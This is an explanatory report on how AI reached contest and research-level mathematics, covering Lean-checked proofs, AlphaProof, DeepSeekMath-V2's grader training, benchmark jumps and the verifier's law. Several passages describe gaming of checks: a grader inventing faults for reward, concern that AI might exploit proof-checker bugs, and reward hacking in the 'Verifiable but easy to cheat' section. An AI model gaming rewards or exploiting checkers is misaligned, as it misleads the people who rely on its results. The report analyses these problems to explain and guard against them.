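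The method of choosing among attempts mattered as much as the number of attempts. Yang and colleagues had each cheap model write three programs per programming task. When the model judged its own programs, 376 of 500 final submissions were correct. Choosing the program that passed the most published example tests gave 453 correct submissions, at lower cost. Mathematics has no such tests, and a model judge did barely better there than a vote, with 186 of 292 answers correct against 182.

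Some systems from 2026 let the attempts share what they find. *PaCoRe* (2026) runs many attempts in parallel, condenses each into a short message, and gives the messages to the next round of attempts, so the total reasoning can exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once. Using about two million tokens, a model with only 8 billion parameters scored 94.5% on the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, compared with 93.2% for GPT-5.

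A drawback of having agents work together is that they make fewer independent attempts. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using 100 agents (copies of a model that act on their own over many steps) on 12 long tasks, including formal proofs. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on ten of the tasks, and beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried a team that large.

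The result follows from simple statistics. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 tries lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of ten about 1.5. Ten teams of ten therefore beat 100 separate tries if teamwork raises the average by more than one standard deviation and leaves the spread unchanged. A single team of 100 has only one try, so it can't benefit from picking the best of several.

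Unsolved problems show what large budgets can and can't buy. Within the limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem on Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark, GPT-6 Astra spent $218 and $247 on the two of 68 problems that it solved, and the whole run cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems:

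| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the benchmark's limit would have excluded them all. The model solved 7% of the problems, up from 3%, but the total cost, most of it for failed attempts, was over $220,000, about eleven times that of the benchmark run.

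All 172 attempts on the other 63 problems failed, so it is unlikely that many of these problems had a pass rate as high as 30%. Three failures on a single problem don't prove that it is out of reach, since a model with a 30% pass rate would fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

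## How did AI get from short answers to full proofs?

The Erdős problems require proofs, and unsolved problems have no answer key. Even when a theorem already has a proof, comparing a model's attempt with it shows little about whether the attempt is correct, because two correct proofs may have hardly a line in common. R1-Zero's training loop rewards answers that match a stored one, so it can't be used to check proofs.

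Training on short answers, which ignores the reasoning, also left models poor at writing proofs. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a correct answer without a proof earns at most one of a problem's seven points, as Epoch AI points out. In mid-2025 the best general models had nearly mastered the short-answer AIME but could solve only two of the six problems on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a national contest in the same format as the IMO.

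Developers got round this by having models write proofs in a language that a computer can check, or by training models to grade proofs written in ordinary English or Chinese.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Checking a formal proof goes all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. This takes so many steps that people leave it to software. Thomas Hales cared about this because he wanted to convince the world that his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, was right. Most of the recent AI work uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

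In Lean, a proof is a piece of data that a small program, the kernel, can check. For example, a proof of "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true" is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel checks that the function's output is a proof of "Q and P". People usually build such functions by typing short commands called tactics, and after each one Lean shows what remains to be proved.

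Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game in which Lean reliably checks every move. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes a network with 3 billion parameters that reads the remaining goals, proposes several tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the tactics in Lean and focuses on the branches that look shortest. One tactic in the paper sets p to the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, which is the first step in the classic proof that there is always a prime larger than n. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, so it learns to prefer short proofs.

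A chess program can always practise from the same starting position, but a prover must train on new statements, and people had written few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. They began with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. The model then turned about one million problems into 80 million formal statements, including many versions of each problem.

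Many of these translations were wrong, but that did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can prove or disprove, and Lean confirms the result either way. A scheduling program gave priority to new statements and to those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time because, as with GRPO, the system learns little from statements it always or never solves.

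For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains while it is answering. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, some simpler and some more general, and AlphaProof trains on them until it can prove the original. The table shows how scores rose with the computing used for each problem, measured in time on one TPU, Google's AI chip. The last two rows include this extra training.

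| Computing per problem | School contests | Past IMO problems (no geometry) | Putnam (undergraduate contest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

From top to bottom, computing increases 360,000-fold and the IMO score by 25 points. Even with 500 days per problem, the system solved about three-quarters of the number theory problems but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

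DeepMind tried an earlier version of AlphaProof on the 2024 IMO as soon as the problems came out. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. Some asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions that...", and for these Gemini suggested hundreds of possible answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved nearly all the wrong ones. It then proved three of the five problems, each after two to three days of extra training, whereas contestants get four and a half hours for three problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, which was silver-medal level, one point short of gold, and the first medal-level score by AI.

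One of the three problems AlphaProof solved was the contest's hardest, which only five contestants got right. Epoch AI was less impressed after examining the proof. A person would build up general properties of the function, but AlphaProof applied the given condition repeatedly until it had a long, tedious case-by-case argument. It solved neither of the combinatorics problems, where this approach was not possible. The silver medal shows that search with an exact check can solve some problems that nearly all contestants miss, but it is weak evidence of mathematical insight.

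### What Lean cannot check

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one a mathematician had in mind. For natural numbers, Lean computes 0 − 1 as 0, so the claim that n − 1 is always less than n is false in Lean when n is 0. Overlooking a convention like this can make a true theorem unprovable or a hard one trivial.

Translation was also one of the weaker parts of AlphaProof. Before the 2024 IMO, its translator correctly translated 60% of 50 representative olympiad problems on the first try, with 81% in algebra but 33% in combinatorics. Experts therefore translated the contest problems themselves.

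The same weakness appeared in OpenAI's release of solutions to open problems in October 2026. About 45% of its 722 papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. But even when a paper has Lean code, its main result may not have been checked. The code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not even state the paper's main result, according to a passage of the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) shared on Mastodon. One paper offers a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary from partway through. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything.

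### Proofs in ordinary language

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which earns 35 points, just enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, as contestants do. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, wrote that progress on long, hard-to-check proofs meant "going beyond the [reinforcement learning] paradigm of clear-cut, verifiable rewards." He gave few details about what had replaced those rewards.

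DeepSeek published one way of doing it four months later. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader and a proof writer together. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs for them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The grader had to list any faults in a proof and score it, and it earned more reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians'.

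Under that reward, a grader could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score, and made the grader's reward depend on that judgment. The second model's average quality rating for the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before.

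The grader then supplied the reward for the proof writer, which had to assess its own work as well. Leaving out a check on layout, the reward was

reward = 0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment

A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the model's self-assessment rates it worthless and explains why, but 0 if the self-assessment rates it perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. The best strategy is to look for faults and fix them before submitting. Without this training, the model tended to rate its proofs correct even when the grader could easily find mistakes.

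As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the grader had to improve too. Shao and colleagues ran the grader many times on each new proof, kept the faults that the second model confirmed, and used the results as fresh training labels. No person labelled anything in the last two rounds. Repetition helps because a grader with a 10% chance of catching a subtle fault in each review would miss it in all 64 independent reviews only about once in 850 cases. Reviews by the same model aren't independent, though, and the grader will miss a fault it can't recognise however many times it reviews the proof.

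For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, reviewed each one 64 times, and rewrote the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed every review. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. They credited the system with solving five of six problems on the 2025 IMO and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Both contests took place before DeepSeek released the model, so its training data may have included the problems or their solutions, but OpenAI's and Google's systems got the same IMO result when the problems were new.

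### Did the 2025 gold medals show a new ability?

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 contest showed little about AI's progress. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The IMO usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one. Chen rated the five problems that AI solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50, a rating matched by only two other IMO problems since 2000. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. The 2025 contest therefore had no problems between those AI could already solve and one far beyond its ability.

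Of the five problems the models solved, four needed only the obvious approach or long routine work. The other was the easiest for people. Its main step is to see that removing a line of points from the edge of a triangle leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, but the models took paragraphs of algebra to show this. None of them found the right answer to the sixth problem.

Epoch AI does credit the models with a gain in reliability, since each had only one submission per problem and left no logical gaps. As in the 50-step example above, a modest drop in errors can produce a large jump in marks. In MathArena's test, the best public model scored 13 points on the same exam on which OpenAI's and Google's experimental models scored 35. The scores jumped even though Epoch AI was probably right that the medals revealed little new mathematical ability.

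The argument doesn't carry over to 2026, because better reliability on medium problems can't explain a perfect score. In July of that year, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had earned full marks at the IMO. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to NDTV. A perfect score requires solving even the hardest problem, and no system solved the hardest one in 2025.

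### Unsolved problems

Once systems could win contests, developers and testers turned to unsolved problems. Besides the Erdős benchmark, Epoch AI has a set called Open Problems, in which a program can test whether a proposed solution works. Lean's timeline puts the first wave of solutions in January 2026, when people working with AI proved open Erdős problems and formalized the proofs.

The famous results came that autumn. In September, Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It translated known mathematics, following a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). The proof completed a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalize. Days later, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, with a full Lean proof. The equations describe how fluids move. Hales lists the result as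 a "forced blowup", meaning a flow driven by an outside force can break down.

The largest result so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that every complex number at which the function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, has a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as it can to its expected value.

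Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), there was no paper, only a four-page note in which Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof working with Claude.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after checking four things:

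- The statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it long before the proof existed.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people built it and got the same proof file.
- The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers that people had written in different programming languages.

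The vetted statement removes the weakness that affected some of OpenAI's files. The extra checkers address a newer worry, that an AI system might exploit a bug in Lean instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, though he has not yet seen an agent exploit one unasked. He had just finished con-leche, a checker formally proved never to accept a false proof, when the Riemann proof appeared, and the community used con-leche to check it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed a shorter version from 25 November, which has about 76,000 lines.

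### How much people guided the work

People contributed very different amounts to these results. On the Erdős benchmark, a system gets only the problem and the budget. For Fermat's Last Theorem, people had supplied the whole mathematical argument decades earlier. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that the formalization took 11 days, with dozens of agents working under one researcher.

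The Navier–Stokes result built on a human research programme. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted his own progress with Alpöge, following a line of work that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had opened up. A reader commenting on the blog Computational Complexity argued that this programme was the key to the result, because the hard part of research is choosing a path, and once people have found a promising one, a large search with a verifier can follow it to the end. The reader expects no such success on P versus NP, the central open problem of theoretical computer science, because nobody has found a path worth searching. The claim is plausible for Navier–Stokes, but it comes from an anonymous commenter who was not involved in OpenAI's work, and the Riemann hypothesis had also resisted people for more than 160 years.

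That case also involved a specialist. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). His account doesn't show whether Claude could have found the proof with a less expert partner, or with none.

### Solving problems and understanding them

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, had signed. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

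The medallists argue that the solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. They fear that a stream of "true/false" results, announced in a rush and without proper credit to earlier work, will disrupt this process. They also worry about students, who learn to do research by working on problems that AI may now solve first.

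Lean makes such haste easier. A Lean proof now serves as a timestamp, as Computational Complexity notes, so people can claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form others can follow. Even experts who welcome AI provers share some of the concern. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists in formal proof warn that a badly run rush to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

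Other mathematicians disagree with the declaration or think it misses the point. Gowers (2026), a Fields medallist, agrees in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that the field faces a crisis, but not that understanding is the one proper aim. Some mathematicians want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others have the opposite priorities. He doesn't want to tell either group that its temperament is wrong.

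*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) adds replies from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, and M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich. Nguyen points out that mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully digested, so building on machine-checked results extends an old habit. Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but also blames the profession. He writes that universities and journals have rewarded producing papers for decades, and that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at it.

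The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that mathematicians can now be certain a proof is correct well before they understand it. The Lean community certified the proof within a day. By the following day, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions and proves none of them outright. Two days is far too short to judge whether the ideas will reach the textbooks, and the AI systems that found the proof may also help people understand it.

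## Which features of a subject make sudden gains likely?

Mathematics had several advantages at once. Many of its problems have a single right answer, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. The internet holds a huge number of exercises, and AI companies badly wanted to do well at them. Mathematics alone therefore can't show which of these advantages mattered. Researchers have proposed lists of the features that matter, and the best tests of those lists are subjects that have some of the features and lack others.

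### The verifier's law

Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that some tasks are much harder to do than to check. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks take about as long to check as to do. For example, the way to check the sum of two 900-digit numbers is to add them again. Still other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

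People can make a task easier to check by preparing materials in advance, for example an answer key for a competition problem or a thorough set of test cases for a programming exercise.

From these observations Wei derives what he calls the verifier's law. It holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He names five properties that make a task suitable for training:

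- objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good
- fast checks: judging a solution takes a few seconds
- checks at scale: a computer can judge many solutions at the same time
- low noise: the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution
- graded reward: the check can rank solutions instead of only accepting or rejecting them

The task of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1 has all five properties. Google's AlphaEvolve system improves its solutions to such problems by repeatedly proposing answers and measuring how good they are. Most mathematics problems lack the fifth property, a graded measure of quality, because an answer is either right or wrong. Wei points out that averaging over many right-or-wrong results still gives a graded measure.

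Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a similar list, which Willison (2025) quotes. Karpathy wants tasks that a model can restart, attempt efficiently and be rewarded for automatically. Wei's list omits restarting, which matters outside mathematics because some tasks can't be repeated the way a proof can. For example, a company can't negotiate the same contract with the same customer twice.

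Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of them. This is weak support because, as Wei himself says, a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. That leaves too few hard-to-check benchmarks for a fair comparison. The law also doesn't predict when AI will solve a task, since AIME answers were as easy to check in 2021 as in 2024. And it covers only tasks that are possible to solve. Epoch AI's Erdős problems come with the most reliable check available, yet GPT-6 Astra failed on nearly all of them. Nobody knows which of the remaining problems are solvable, so the law can't be used to predict which ones AI will solve.

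Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) add a condition about the model in *ARC Prize 2025*. They argue that AI can reliably automate a task, with no new science, if the model's pretraining text covers enough knowledge about the task and the task provides a verifiable feedback signal. They cite the gold medals at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a perfect score at that year's top university programming contest, and progress on the second, harder version of ARC-AGI, the set of grid puzzles used in their own contest. In these puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

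The knowledge condition fits the earlier experiments in which Llama gained little from reinforcement learning until it had been trained on more mathematical text. The ARC puzzles fit it less well. They need hardly any knowledge beyond what small children have, and two tiny systems solved some of them with no pretraining. One, with 7 million parameters, scored 45% on the first version. The other, with 76,000 parameters, scored 20% after training on only the puzzle it was solving. They could learn because each puzzle's examples can be used to reject wrong rules.

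On the harder version, the two systems scored 8% and 4%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a large pretrained model, scored 31%. It scored 54% when a program made it revise its answers repeatedly, which raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. A good feedback signal can apparently make up for missing knowledge on easy puzzles, but much less on hard ones.

Chollet and colleagues also stress that collecting knowledge and building verifiers is expensive, specialised work. The subjects AI masters next therefore depend partly on what people are willing to pay for.

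### Benchmarks that jumped and benchmarks that didn't

In its 2025 analysis of reasoning training, Epoch AI also compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on every benchmark for which it had scores for both. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others showed gains of more than five percentage points. On mock AIME papers, reasoning models scored far above the slowly rising trend of the ordinary ones. Scores hardly changed on GeoBench, which asks the model to guess the latitude and longitude at which a photograph was taken, or on Lech Mazur's writing benchmark, which asks for coherent and engaging fiction.

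The fiction test fits the verifier's law, since a program can't easily tell whether a story is engaging. GeoBench does not fit the law, because its task seems to have all five of Wei's properties. The distance between the guess and the true location is objective, instant to compute and finely graded. Epoch AI suggests that weak image understanding may have held the models back, or that companies had put less work into this skill than into mathematics. VPCT, a test of simple physics from pictures, is evidence against the first explanation, because reasoning models did notably better on it.

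By contrast, reasoning models did better than expected on AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers that ought to be hard to train for. Several of them, including o1 and o3-mini, beat GPT-4.5, a model known for good writing that had probably used more computing power in training. Epoch AI concluded that ease of checking answers and the need to understand images probably both matter, but that it is hard to predict how much reasoning will help on any particular benchmark.

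Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found another exception in WeirdML, a programming test. Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, and a single straight line fitted its whole history best. The paper also examined the institute's general index, an index built from several mathematics tests, and the length of software tasks that models can complete. On all three, reasoning models brought a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before.

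WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, with no outside tools, and scores the code by how accurate its predictions are. This scoring is automatic and graded, but here too progress did not speed up. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on these restricted conditions. It also warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

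Lack of effort is thus a plausible explanation for both GeoBench and WeirdML, but differences in effort also make the successes harder to interpret. AI companies have targeted mathematics and programming, so the gains there could come from easy checking, from the extra work or from both. Companies choose these subjects partly because they are easy to train on, and partly because success in them impresses people and, in programming, earns money. Separating the two causes would require a subject that is hard to check but has had as much work as mathematics, and the comparison of benchmarks did not include one.

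Some of the gain in any subject also comes from models getting better at everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how different tests rank the same models. The median rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, is 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different ones. A model that is good at mathematics is therefore usually good at programming too. But both figures are somewhat inflated, because newer models outscore much older ones on almost any test. Rankings also don't measure the size of the gains. Two tests can rank models in the same order even if scores rise from 10% to 90% on one and from 50% to 55% on the other.

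### Jumps in older technologies

Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports on the research group AI Impacts' search for sudden progress outside AI. It covers 37 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of Atlantic crossings. The group measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and a new machine raised it by 30, the jump would be 30 years. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, also from AI Impacts, gives the example of computer chess, which gained a little over five years of progress at once in 2007.

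Ten events in the study clearly brought more than a hundred years of progress at once. They include the Egyptian pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons. Grace found no such jump in the two AI trends, computer chess and image recognition.

By this measure, the arrival of reasoning models was also a small jump, equal to about fifteen months of average AI progress on Epoch AI's central estimate and about two and a half years at the top of its range. But AI progress is so fast that fifteen months of it can be enough to saturate a hard test. The measure also doesn't work when scores start near zero, as they did on FrontierMath in 2024. AI Impacts treats first steps from zero separately because they would count as infinitely many years of progress.

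The ten events can't show how common large jumps are, because the group mostly studied technologies that people already suspected of having one. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 (24%) had a big discontinuity, and guessed that about 10% would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. These are one person's judgments after a quick look at each technology. If they are roughly right, most technologies never make a very large jump, so it is more useful to know what caused the jumps that did happen.

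One cause is a threshold that a technology must pass before its gradual progress shows up in a record. For example, the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. But early planes could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. By the time planes had the range, in 1919, sixteen years of gradual improvement had also made them much faster, and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic averaged about four times the liners' record speed.

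Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any plane of the time. Grace points out that someone who watched rocket speeds rise could have predicted the jump.

As with a plane's range, an AI model's abilities can improve smoothly but have to reach a certain level before its scores rise. Its reliability at each step can improve for years before it is high enough to get through a long problem, and reinforcement learning can't start on a problem until the model's pass rate rises above zero. The first success may look unimpressive. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, notes that the 1919 nonstop transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing in Ireland, and that first versions are usually poor but improve quickly.

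A sudden rise in investment is the second cause, and nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. The project that built them cost about $23 billion in 2018 money, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The jump also happened because nuclear fission was a newly discovered source of energy, and because a bomb needs a minimum mass of material to work at all, which is another threshold.

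The parallel in AI is looser. Lambert guesses that the share of computing OpenAI used after pretraining rose about tenfold between o1 and o3, but the increase went to a method that o1 had already shown to work.

The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, may be a better parallel for subjects that AI companies have neglected. It fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record Grace knows of was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate and carried little explosive, and Grace thinks it may have been possible to build one for some time, but not worth doing until Germany wanted to frighten the people of Paris. Similarly, an AI score can stay low because nobody has tried to raise it, then jump when somebody does.

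If smaller and less certain jumps are included, trends in a single product feature, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps in the study, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. A score in one school subject is similarly narrow, so individual benchmarks should jump more often than broad indices of AI ability. Jumps also tended to come at the start of faster progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it matches the jump and steeper trend that Epoch AI later found for reasoning models.

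### Verifiable but easy to cheat

A check can be objective, fast and cheap and still reward the wrong thing. The proxy gap is the difference between what an automatic check rewards and what people want. Reinforcement learning makes this gap more serious because it strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward.

*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a set-up that makes the problem easy to see. A small Qwen model works out short arithmetic expressions. Each prompt also mentions a classmate's answer, which is right 30% of the time. The reward is

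reward = 0.5 × estimated chance that the answer is right + 0.5 if it matches the classmate's

The estimate comes from a simple classifier that the researchers trained on 4,096 of the model's early answers. The classifier rates a right answer above a wrong one about 89% of the time, which is fairly good. But when the classmate is wrong, a correct answer can get a reward of at most 0.5, while copying the classmate gets at least 0.5. A model that maximised this reward would always copy and be right 30% of the time.

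Low noise, which is on Wei's list, does not fully prevent this. Here the classifier was accurate on the answers the model gave before training, but training pushes the model towards answers that the reward overrates. This can also happen by accident. Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell.

Mathematics has an unusually small proxy gap, the difference between passing a check and doing the task correctly. An exact match with a stored number is hard to fake, although a model can reach the number by faulty reasoning. The proof checker Lean accepts only valid proofs, although the statement proved may not be the intended one. Software has a larger gap. *SWE-RM* (2025) reports that automated pipelines build most of the training tasks for software repair, and that nobody has checked the quality of the tests in those tasks. A faulty repair may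 therefore pass.

For tasks such as filling in forms or using a browser, *UI-Mate* (2026) requires every checking program to return 0 at the start of the task and 1 at the correct finish. That rule catches many broken checks but not all of them. If the task is to book the cheapest flight to Oslo, a program that only checks whether a flight was booked will satisfy the rule, but it will also return 1 for the most expensive flight. *UI-Mate* adds a second stage that looks for such flaws and repairs them.

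### A checklist

The proposals and the evidence suggest seven features to look for in a subject: an easy, reliable way to check answers, a large stock of problems, a pass rate above zero, self-contained digital tasks, quick feedback, all-or-nothing scoring and room for more effort.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) is the closest existing attempt to score such features, though it covers jobs rather than subjects. It used a language model to rate 17,951 tasks from a database of American occupations. Tasks that need a human body, about 44% of the total, scored zero. The model rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how easily someone can verify the result, how cheaply software can simulate the setting and how soon feedback arrives. The index is the average of the eight ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Data entry keyers scored highest,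 at 76.

Averaging the ratings lets a strong feature make up for a weak one. A task rated 10 on seven features and 1 on verification would get 87.5, higher than any occupation in the index. If a verifiable signal is a necessary condition, as Chollet and colleagues argue, such a task should score close to zero. The ratings also tend to rise and fall together, and a single factor accounts for 69% of the variation, so it is hard to tell which features matter most, even with this many tasks. Three different models gave nearly the same results for occupations, which makes the index consistent but not necessarily correct. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink list comparing the index with actual automation as a next step.

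Even with a good automatic checker, reinforcement learning has little to learn from if every attempt gets the same result. For *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built 1,877 exercises in diagnosing failed AI training runs, with an automatic checker that gives partial credit. After a model had learned from worked demonstrations, reinforcement learning added only 0.22 points, a gain indistinguishable from chance. Most of the remaining errors were identical in every attempt, which probably left the algorithm with few differences to learn from. The run lasted only 60 steps, far fewer than R1-Zero's, so a longer one might have done better.

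The number of problems available for training depends on how much work each one takes to make. Mathematics had a head start because people have been writing exercises with answers for centuries. R1-Zero and AlphaProof were both trained on very large sets of problems. A computer-use task needs an instruction, a starting state and a checking program that all agree. *UI-Mate* describes these tasks as expensive to write by hand, so its researchers used software to generate them.

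Slow checks limit how much a model can practise. In the theorem-proving experiments of *RLVP* (2026), the graphics chips that run the model sat almost idle while an ordinary processor checked each step. Software tests are also slow to run, and *SWE-RM* gives this as one reason models improve slowly when trained on software, especially when the reward is only 0 or 1.

Outside computing, the delays are far longer. Cao and Yang (2026) note in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that a biological hypothesis may take months to test and a drug years. In those cases, people at least know what success would look like. Cao and Yang distinguish them from the harder case of a new concept, such as entropy or the gene, whose value shows only in the later work it makes possible. No existing check could have measured that value at the time, so a faster check would not have helped.

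Unlike the other features, all-or-nothing scoring makes gains look more sudden without making a model learn faster. It usually hinders learning, which is why Wei lists graded reward. Progress looks most abrupt when developers can train on partial credit but the published score counts only complete success.

In the table, "strong" means that a calculation or experiment isolates the feature's effect, "moderate" means that several separate cases are consistent with that effect, and "weak" means that the effect is plausible but hard to separate from those of the other features.

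| Feature | Question to ask about a subject | Evidence | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, reliable check | Can a program judge attempts correctly, even after long training against it? | Strong that it helps | R1-Zero and AlphaProof learned mainly from automatic checks; GeoBench and WeirdML suggest that a check is not enough |
| Large stock of problems | Are there many thousands of varied problems, or can software make them? | Moderate | The large gains used very large sets, but these studies did not vary the number alone |
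| Pass rate above zero | Do current models succeed at least occasionally? | Strong | It follows from the training formula, and models with better preparation gained more |
| Self-contained digital task | Can a model do the whole task on a computer and then start again? | Weak | Nearly all benchmarks are like this, so there is little to compare them with |
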